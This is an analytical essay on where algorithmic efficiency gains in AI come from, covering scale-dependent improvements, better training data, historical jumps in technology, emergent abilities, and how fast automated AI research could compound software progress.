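Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They ran ablations, experiments that replace one part of a system with an older version and measure how much more computing the system then needs. They tested several changes, including changes to how a network keeps track of word order and how training adjusts its weights. Most reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two.

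The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older kind of network, but a network with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Including published estimates for improvements the experiments didn't cover brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is scale-dependent improvement, an efficiency gain that grows with training compute. They compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design for text before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can look back directly at every earlier token. Epoch AI reports that in the first version of the study, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A revised version gives similar figures of 7.9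 and 29 at two fixed levels of error.

For each design, the error fell with training compute C according to a simple rule:

error above the minimum possible = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If developers increase a Transformer's compute tenfold, they need to increase an LSTM's by a factor of 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about 24, to match the improvement. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold.

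The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a bigger network and more text. The 2020 study of scaling laws implied that with ten times the compute, developers should make the network 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. The 2022 study, known as Chinchilla after a model its team trained, found that both should grow about 3.2-fold. The two approaches perform about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the older one falls further behind as runs get larger. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake lasted two years because it had made little difference until runs got larger, and because finding it took many expensive training runs.

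Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The first two factors make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. The remaining gap from 22,000 is only 6.5-fold, and better data or small improvements left out of the tests might explain it.

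Their largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so they extrapolated the trend by a factor of more than 100,000. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction moves the estimate of 3,360 to anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Nobody has spent years learning to train giant LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap with Transformers. Even so, an earlier study of speech recognition also found that Transformers improve faster with scale. The basic finding is fairly convincing, but the total could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

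This dependence on scale also changes what the yearly rates mean. Suppose developers had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and afterwards changed only the size of their training runs. Their methods would still seem to improve every year compared with LSTMs. Using the study's first set of figures, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, mostly because of the Transformer.

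Other improvements may also depend on scale. "Mixture of experts" models, such as DeepSeek-V3, use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20-fold at 10²⁰. The two studies disagree on the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

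### Better data

Developers have also improved their training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). The two have nearly the same design and training method, but Qwen3 is far better. He thinks the main reason is that Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 had huge amounts of specially made mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each took in about $1 billion a year.

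Millidge based this mainly on his experience in the field, and suggested testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did so with a public design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the two separate gains.

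This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because even the oldest design in the experiment was a Transformer. The experiment also used a hundred-millionth of Astra's compute. Several of the newer features exist mainly to keep very large training runs from failing, so they don't help in a small one. A large network may also gain less from carefully selected text, since it has room to learn from poor text as well as good. Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough compute, not filtering the data at all worked best.

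Byrnes had already made a rough breakdown of nanochat's 600-fold saving on the cost of GPT-2:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithm) × 2.5 (tuning for particular hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

He chose these factors, rather than measuring them, to see whether his general picture was plausible. But his 5 and 8 are quite close to the 3.7 and 12 that Patel and Han later found over a similar period. A fivefold gain in seven years is only about 26% a year.

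Dario Amodei's estimate of about fourfold a year is much higher. He says leading companies often find improvements of around 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and very occasionally 10-fold. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suspects that this estimate counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, falls to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate, and then gets back to 60%. The recovery may feel like a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but multiplying it by the growth in hardware overstates the total. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it. Amodei may also know of improvements that no company has published.

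The importance of data supports part of Robin Hanson's view. Thousands of experts have written examples and built practice tasks, each of which helps with a limited range of work. Millidge, much like Byrnes, takes this as a sign that current models lack the core learning ability an AGI would need. He also expects AGI to take somewhat longer, because covering every human skill by hand would be slow and expensive.

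The results for algorithms are less favourable to Hanson, who expects many small improvements. There have been many, and most were small, but two may account for most of the gain. The first reasoning models were probably another large step. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as using about ten times the training compute would have.

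### What a small budget can find

An improvement that helps only in large training runs may still take little compute to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. Researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2 could still have developed about half of them, as could researchers limited to eight H100 chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training, because they only made the same calculations run faster.

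The experiments for the original Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 could do that much arithmetic in about 11 hours. A small team with modest hardware can therefore make a discovery that later saves other people hundreds of times as much computing.

These figures leave out failed experiments, the later work of checking that an idea holds up at scale, and whatever the leading companies have kept secret. Among innovations that needed training runs, the computing used for each was growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical one would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, about as much as the lifetime anchor. Barnett still expects that researchers with less hardware would learn to use it more carefully and look for different kinds of improvement.

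Some researchers have also looked for systems that need very little computing to run. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network from 2025 with only 7 million weights, solves visual puzzles by repeatedly revising its answer. Its strong scores on the ARC-AGI tests seemed to show that reasoning doesn't require a huge model.

Later tests made this look less impressive. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a public version that solved 40% of 400 puzzles. It got that score by answering 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and choosing the most common answer. With one attempt at each original puzzle, it solved 29%. The repeated revision hardly mattered, since the model had found nearly all the correct answers after the first round.

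The model also received a code that identified each puzzle. When the researchers replaced only this code with a neutral or random one, the model solved nothing. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the code may retrieve a solution method stored for that puzzle, though they didn't look inside the network to check. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that models of this type have scored no higher than the low double digits on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. To handle new puzzles well, these models apparently need both the codes and the rest of the network to be retrained.

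A network this small can be very efficient at a narrow kind of puzzle, and solving 29% at the first attempt is an achievement. But it can't just be given an unfamiliar task and learn it, so it is little evidence that a general learner could be equally small.

### Large steps and sudden jumps

The Transformer gives some support to people who expect a simple core. It was one idea that took little hardware to test, and decades of work on other designs had missed it. But it didn't produce a very large jump when it appeared. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 compute levels. Training compute for notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year, so the gain was equal to about three years of growth. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of only 7.2-fold, or about a year and a half of growth. The rest of the Transformer's advantage came gradually as developers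 built larger models, which is roughly what people who think computing sets the pace would expect.

An improvement whose benefit grows with scale can cause a larger and more sudden jump if it is discovered later. If researchers had scaled up LSTMs until 2023 and only then found the Transformer, its advantage would have been larger, at about 352-fold, which equals four years of growth in compute.

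A growing advantage also makes an improvement harder to miss. Forethought argues that by 2026 even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, perhaps by 100-fold rather than the 1,000-fold of a well-built one. So developers probably wouldn't overlook such a method for decades while their training runs kept growing. They could still overlook a method that did worse than existing ones in small experiments. Only someone willing to risk a large training run could discover its value, and the first successful attempt might be a considerable surprise.

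Byrnes thinks the small gains since 2018 show instead that researchers quickly get close to the best performance an approach allows. If so, the first brain-like AI wouldn't need years of further work to become efficient, and its takeoff could be sudden. He considers the comparison with language models fairly weak evidence, but he thinks the differences between the two kinds of AI make a sudden takeoff even more likely. The brain-like AI he describes wouldn't depend on training data for its abilities, and it would need so little computing that researchers could test changes much faster.

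The LSTM gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers may well have got close to the best an LSTM could do, but they had not yet found a far more efficient design. Similarly, the first brain-like algorithm that works might attract everyone's attention and still use hundreds of times more computing than a better version that requires another invention. The thousandfold saving would then arrive in at least two steps, and many more people would be looking for the second.

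## Precedents for sudden jumps: technology, human evolution and AI itself

When the Transformer appeared, it was worth at most about three years of growth in computing. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks for much larger steps in the history of other technologies. It covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the brightness of lamps.

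The researchers started from inventions that people associate with sudden progress, such as the cotton gin, and then looked for a measure with enough historical data. They extended the earlier trend to the date of each new record and counted how many years the record was ahead of that trend.

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. In all there were 88 jumps of more than ten years, and 39 of those exceeded a century. Many came from patchy records, where it is hard to say what the trend was. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, therefore counted separately the jumps that clearly broke an established trend. Only ten events did this by more than a century, including these seven:

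| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | about 2,100 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | about 350 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
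| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Physicists had discovered fission only a few years earlier, and it releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so a bomb with too little does nothing. The American government spent the equivalent of $23 billion on the project, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Even this jump depends on the measure, because the first bombs were not clearly a cheaper way of causing an explosion.

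The Atlantic flight was more predictable. Plane speeds had been rising faster than ship speeds, but no plane could cross the ocean, so this progress didn't appear in the record for crossing it. When planes' range reached about 1,600 miles, sixteen years of improvement entered the record at once, and the crossing became about four times as fast. Grace points out that someone watching rockets could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way. Specialists might likewise foresee Byrnes's brain-like AI.

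### How rare is rare?

In its earlier analysis, AI Impacts called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low", but it had then verified only about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress. After the full count, Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. The average trend had a clear jump equal to more than a century of progress about once in a thousand years, and such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress.

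At the yearly rate, a given trend has about a 2% chance of such a jump in the next twenty years. But if AGI is a particular level of ability that AI will eventually reach, the chance that a large jump carries AI past that level is closer to 14%. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

They also found far more jumps in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in broader or more technical measures. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. It is easier to break one record by a wide margin if the result doesn't have to be good at anything else. The Great Eastern, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss.

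Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look bigger in slow fields. Nuclear weapons multiplied explosive power by about 2,000. If effective compute in AI grows 50-fold a year, a factor of 2,000 equals only two years of progress, and a ten-year jump would need a factor of about 10¹⁷. A sudden advance in AI could therefore be enormous and still fall short of a ten-year threshold, which suits slower fields such as ships and bridges.

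A more basic objection is that a trend can exist only for something that already works. AI Impacts excludes the first appearance of anything, and AGI might be a first. For example, no machine has founded and run a large company alone, so there is no trend to extend. New things can also start high on some measures. The first plane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had built up to it from tiny planes.

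AI Impacts answers that if a new ability mattered, some older and broader measure would jump too. For example, a machine that could run companies would greatly change how well people can turn money into profit, which they have long been trying to do. This is a good answer, because it means the study should have caught most of the firsts that mattered. But such firsts are still possible, since planes had no record for crossing the Atlantic until they beat every ship.

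### From apes to science

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago. About 35 million letters of DNA, a little over 1%, differ between the two species, and about half of those changes occurred in the human line. If only a tenth of the genome matters, fewer than two million of the human changes had any effect, and many of those had nothing to do with the brain. Yet human technology has advanced as far as landing people on the Moon, while chimpanzees use tools such as sticks for catching termites. Yudkowsky and others conclude that a small change to a mind can have a vast effect once the mind is nearly good enough, and that the same could happen with AI.

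Evolution doesn't seem to have made this change by adding a new kind of machinery. In 2009 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, as expected for a primate brain of that size. A chimpanzee has about 28 billion. A small genetic change can also enlarge a brain. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put a gene found only in humans into marmoset embryos, and their normally smooth cortex grew larger and began to fold.

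If the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, then any simple core algorithm is probably much older than humanity, and apes have it too. This fits the view that progress depends mainly on computing power, since more of the same kind of brain apparently produced new abilities. But the number of neurons can't explain everything, because by one count pilot whales have about twice as many in the cortex as we do. AI networks have also more than tripled in size several times, and no single tripling has produced anything like the difference between a chimpanzee and a scientist.

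#### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. It favoured animals that left more surviving offspring, and a chimpanzee slightly better at inventing or teaching might leave no more than its neighbours. Chimpanzees may therefore be much worse at technology than animals with brains that size could be. Once selection favoured the necessary skills, progress was fast because there were many easy improvements to make. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so he expects them to make the easy improvements as they go.

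AI Impacts adds that if this is right, it should be possible to build a mind with a chimpanzee-sized brain that does what people do, but somewhat worse. Language models give this some support. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a chimpanzee's brain would do about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. DeepSeek-V3, which can explain calculus, uses about an eightieth of that to write 50 tokens a second.

Culture may also account for much of the difference. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but people with brains like ours began farming only about 12,000 years ago and doing modern science about 400 years ago. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about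 74% right and the apes about a third.

A culture still needs learners who can absorb it, and a slight improvement in learning can greatly increase how much the culture retains. If each generation copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for about 1 ÷ (1 − p) generations. That is 10 generations at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A smooth improvement in copying could therefore cause an abrupt rise in technology, whatever evolution was selecting for. The rise would be less abrupt if easy skills became durable well before difficult ones, which seems likely.

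An AI doesn't have to wait for culture to accumulate, because it can learn from what people have already written. But language models have been doing that for years, so AI has already made part of the gain gradually.

#### Would people overlook it too?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked whether human developers would do better than evolution. He broke Christiano's reply into two claims. He gave a 50% chance to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the second, that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Researchers can spend a long time looking in the wrong direction while computing power builds up, and AI could then improve very quickly when someone finds the missing change.

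If the claims are independent, Ngo's numbers imply only a 15% chance that both are true. Even so, he became only slightly more inclined to expect a fast takeoff, partly because he wasn't sure these were the right questions. One reader rejected the idea that evolution had searched for culture in the wrong place, arguing that evolution had no such aim, whereas AI researchers are trying to make AI more capable.

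The objection is right about evolution, but people who are looking can still miss things. For two years, developers trained networks that were too large for the amount of text they used, and correcting this took no new invention. That example supports Ngo's general point but suggests a modest delay. The comparison with apes can't show whether researchers will overlook something much more important for decades, because that depends on how they search, and evolution searched in a completely different way.

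### AlphaGo

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs took more than thirty years to get from a human beginner's level to beating the world's best player. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the main advances before AlphaGo included a new search method in 2006 and neural networks from late 2014, along with more computing power.

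In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. In tests it also won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. This came at least ten years earlier than some experts had expected, but it was closer to the trend in Go programs' ratings. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended that trend and predicted that programs would overtake the best human players in about four years, which would make AlphaGo slightly late. Progress slowed after 2011, however, so someone who extended the trend again in 2015 would have expected AlphaGo's level of play later, perhaps by a few years.

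Hardware explains part of the surprise. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs, far more hardware than any earlier Go program had used. Changing only the hardware could raise its rating from about 2,200 to over 3,000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional.

*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that AlphaGo contained very little new technology and still broke the trend. He is right that a few missing pieces can make a large difference. But much of the jump happened because, as Christiano argues, a rich company entered a neglected field. Language models are not a neglected field, so no company could now surprise their developers merely by outspending hobbyists. AlphaGo is a better precedent for a jump in some area of AI that the large companies still ignore.

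### Abilities that appear at a certain size

Jumps might also come from scaling up a familiar method. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On some kinds of arithmetic, for example, models got almost nothing right until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply.

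In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring often creates this effect. Suppose the answer to a problem has ten digits, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If errors in different digits are independent, its score is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
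|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model gets steadily better at predicting single digits, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit instead, many of the sudden improvements disappeared. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the underlying probabilities as following a smooth, predictable curve.

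Some jumps in ability still appear when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues scored models on exam questions by the probability they gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually. The models still made no progress until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes that the jumps disappear under different scoring, citing tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic spelling.

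All-or-nothing scoring can also be the right choice, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the choice of score should depend on what it means to master the task. So what people can do with a model can change suddenly even when the curve is smooth, though a smooth curve may help developers predict the change.

An ability that emerges at a certain model size doesn't necessarily arrive suddenly, either. Developers who train models of every size on the way up will see it arrive over months or years, and would see it all at once only if they skipped the sizes in between.

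### The step in 2024

The clearest recent change in the pace of AI progress came with the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of progress and checked which best predicted later results. On three of the four, the best fit overall was one straight line for reasoning models and another for other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

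Those three measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The Epoch index uses a statistical model to estimate, from the results of many tests, both how capable each AI model is and how hard each test is, much as one might compare students who sat different exams. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts at writing a working program, with no outside tools. It had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

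Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough estimate of the jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0 in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6 in September. At 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning, the record would have been 131.4 by then, so o1-mini was 5.3 points ahead, or about ten months of progress. But between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the record had risen by only about 3 points a year, and at that rate the jump was worth two years of progress. By December, when o1 scored 142.7, AI was between one and a half and nearly four years ahead of the old trend, depending on which rate is used.

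That was a jump by the definition used here, but a small one by AI Impacts' standards, and it took two models. It fits a pattern in the history of technology. Grace found that 15 trends had sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change came with a jump.

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174, at most five months of progress above the trend. The index can barely detect a jump that small, because its 90% range for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is more than five months of progress.

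### Time horizons

METR's measure uses human time instead of points. As *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains, researchers record how long skilled people take to do various tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as that time increases. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

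In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, and that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, but it is steady growth, not a sudden jump.

Single models have sometimes seemed to leap ahead. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the record time horizon on METR's tasks rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, two and a half months later. At the average rate from 2019 to 2025, a little under two doublings a year, that gain would have taken almost nine months, so Opus 4.6 was about six months ahead of the trend. At one doubling every four months, it was less than three months ahead. Both estimates are uncertain, because the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran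 from 5.3 to 66 hours and METR had few tasks that long.

Cotra concluded in March that her January forecast, a median of 24 hours by the end of 2026, was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is fairly close to that forecast, but the two aren't strictly comparable because METR had added harder tasks by then.

The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the people timed on the tasks were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Most of that error would affect every model alike, so it wouldn't necessarily look like a jump.

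### What an average can hide

A jump in one skill can barely show in a broad index. If an index were the plain average of ten skills, each rising by 14 points a year, a sudden gain of 50 points in one skill would equal more than three and a half years of progress in that skill. The index would rise by only 5 points, or about four months of progress.

Mathematics in 2026 is an example of a sudden jump in AI. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier, while Fable 5 scored 88%. Fable 5 came out about six months after Opus 4.5, and the gap between them on the Epoch index was 12.5 points, or about eleven months of progress. The percentages exaggerate the difference, because test scores rise fastest when models are just becoming able to solve the problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about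 75% between the two releases, so the field as a whole moved in smaller steps.

Averages hide even more when a skill has no test. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work in November 2026, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. METR got a similar result when it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

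A new learning algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects would probably make the most difference here. If AI suddenly became able to learn an unfamiliar job in a few weeks, the index might rise by only a few points, since the models already do very well on many of its tests, but customers who had been waiting to hand over whole jobs would notice at once.

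## Whether AI-run research could close the gap quickly

If today's learning algorithms use far more computing than they need, AI systems that do AI research might find much more efficient ones within months, perhaps through many ordinary improvements rather than one major discovery. Whether they could do this depends on how much less computing better algorithms would need, and on whether each improvement speeds up the search for the next.

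### The room for improvement

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) compares AI training with the lifetime anchor, the 10²⁴ FLOP a human brain may perform by adulthood. It assumes a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If each of those operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same figure.

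Training GPT-6 Astra took about 10²⁷ FLOP, so the gap is a thousandfold, or only tenfold if the brain's computing speed is at the top of Carlsmith's range. Part of the gap may come from the head start that evolution gives a newborn, which a better algorithm wouldn't necessarily provide.

Forethought thinks AI could learn more efficiently than the brain does. People spend little of their childhood studying, and their lessons could be much better. Brains are also very large for the amount of experience they get. If the scaling laws for language models applied to brains, a brain would learn best from about 10,000 times as much data as a lifetime provides. Unlike a program, a brain also can't copy what one patch of cortex has learned into another.

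Forethought estimates that going beyond the brain's efficiency could save another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, for a total of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ with a midpoint of 10¹². Starting from Astra's real training run lowers the midpoint to 10¹⁰. The brain is a working example of the first part of this saving. Tom Davidson based the estimate for the rest on guesses from people he interviewed, as he explains in the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, and he calls the results especially speculative.

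### How improvements could feed on themselves

Better chips could help too, but they take time to manufacture, whereas new software can run on existing chips the same day. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

The hardware that trained the system could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it to do research, though they might be slow at first. If each copy needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would match only a few thousand experts. But any improvement in efficiency would let the company run more copies.

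Suppose one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the ideas in two papers let twice as many researchers run on the same chips. Later doublings take more papers, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The table compares two cases, one where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last and one where it takes 1.5 times as many.

| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed (3 times as many each round) | Months taken | Papers needed (1.5 times as many each round) | Months taken |
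|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the number of papers needed triples from one doubling to the next, it outgrows the staff and progress slows. If it grows exactly twofold, every doubling takes two months. If it rises by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. A real process would run into some limit before then.

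Eth and Davidson express this with a number *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. An improvement that makes each researcher smarter counts as a doubling if it adds as much to research output as twice the number of copies would. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers share it:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

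Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The two cases in the table have *r* values of about 1.7 and 0.6.

The threshold plays the same role as Yudkowsky's k, and a feedback loop can exist without reaching it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including those working on the next photocopier, but the effect was far too weak to sustain itself.

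Small differences in *r* matter a great deal. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month, as Eth and Davidson do for illustration, and *r* never changes. A thousandfold gain, enough to close the gap between Astra and the lifetime anchor, takes ten doublings:

| *r* | Time for a thousandfold gain on fixed hardware |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 10 months |
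| 2 | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 2.7 months |

Even if progress slowed over time, it could be fast at first. With an *r* of 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months. But the automated researchers would eventually fall behind the tenfold yearly gain that Epoch AI estimates for recent years, a rate that produces a thousandfold improvement in three years. Growing hardware contributed to that earlier trend.

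These times also assume that a thousand researchers working for a month achieve as much as one working for a thousand months. In practice the thousand would duplicate some of each other's work, which would bring both the fast and the slow cases closer to steady growth.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate *r* from history by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Epoch AI estimated it at 1.4 for image recognition from 2012 to 2022, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, measuring effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch AI's central estimates for computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1), learning Atari games from less data (1.6) and programs that solve logic puzzles (3.5).

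They then adjust these estimates by judgement. Such estimates mostly leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Including the improvements might double *r*, and including the new abilities might double it again, which suggests a value between 1 and 4. Because hardware would no longer be growing, they cut the range to between 0.5 and 2. In the table above, an *r* of 0.5 corresponds to 85 years and an *r* of 2 to about three months.

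So the data hardly narrow down the answer. Eth and Davidson put the chance of accelerating progress on fixed hardware at 30 to 60%, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts it at about 50%. Earlier estimates assumed that language models became three times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI now thinks ten times is closer. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings a year instead of 1.6, so this correction alone would roughly double *r* for language models.

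Whatever *r* is now, it must eventually fall, because software can't keep improving forever on the same chips. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect this to happen when AI is just above human level. People differ widely in ability, and the brain's apparent efficiency suggests that the first automated researchers would still have a lot of room to improve.

### Does computing limit the search?

All these estimates come from a period when researchers had more computing every year. They need it for experiments, because they can't know whether an idea for training a network works until they train one. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas work in small tests but fail in large ones. Other ideas work only in larger models. Training models to reason, for example, would probably have been a waste of time with anything as small as GPT-2, so researchers limited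 to such models might have given up on it.

Scale-dependent improvements strengthen the objection, because some past progress may have needed no new research, only larger training runs that got more out of inventions like the Transformer. Forethought calculates that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months, instead of every 7, if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP after 2017. Halving the rate of progress halves the estimate of *r*. If the same correction applied to image recognition, its estimate would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, and progress would fade.

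Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that combines the two inputs:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

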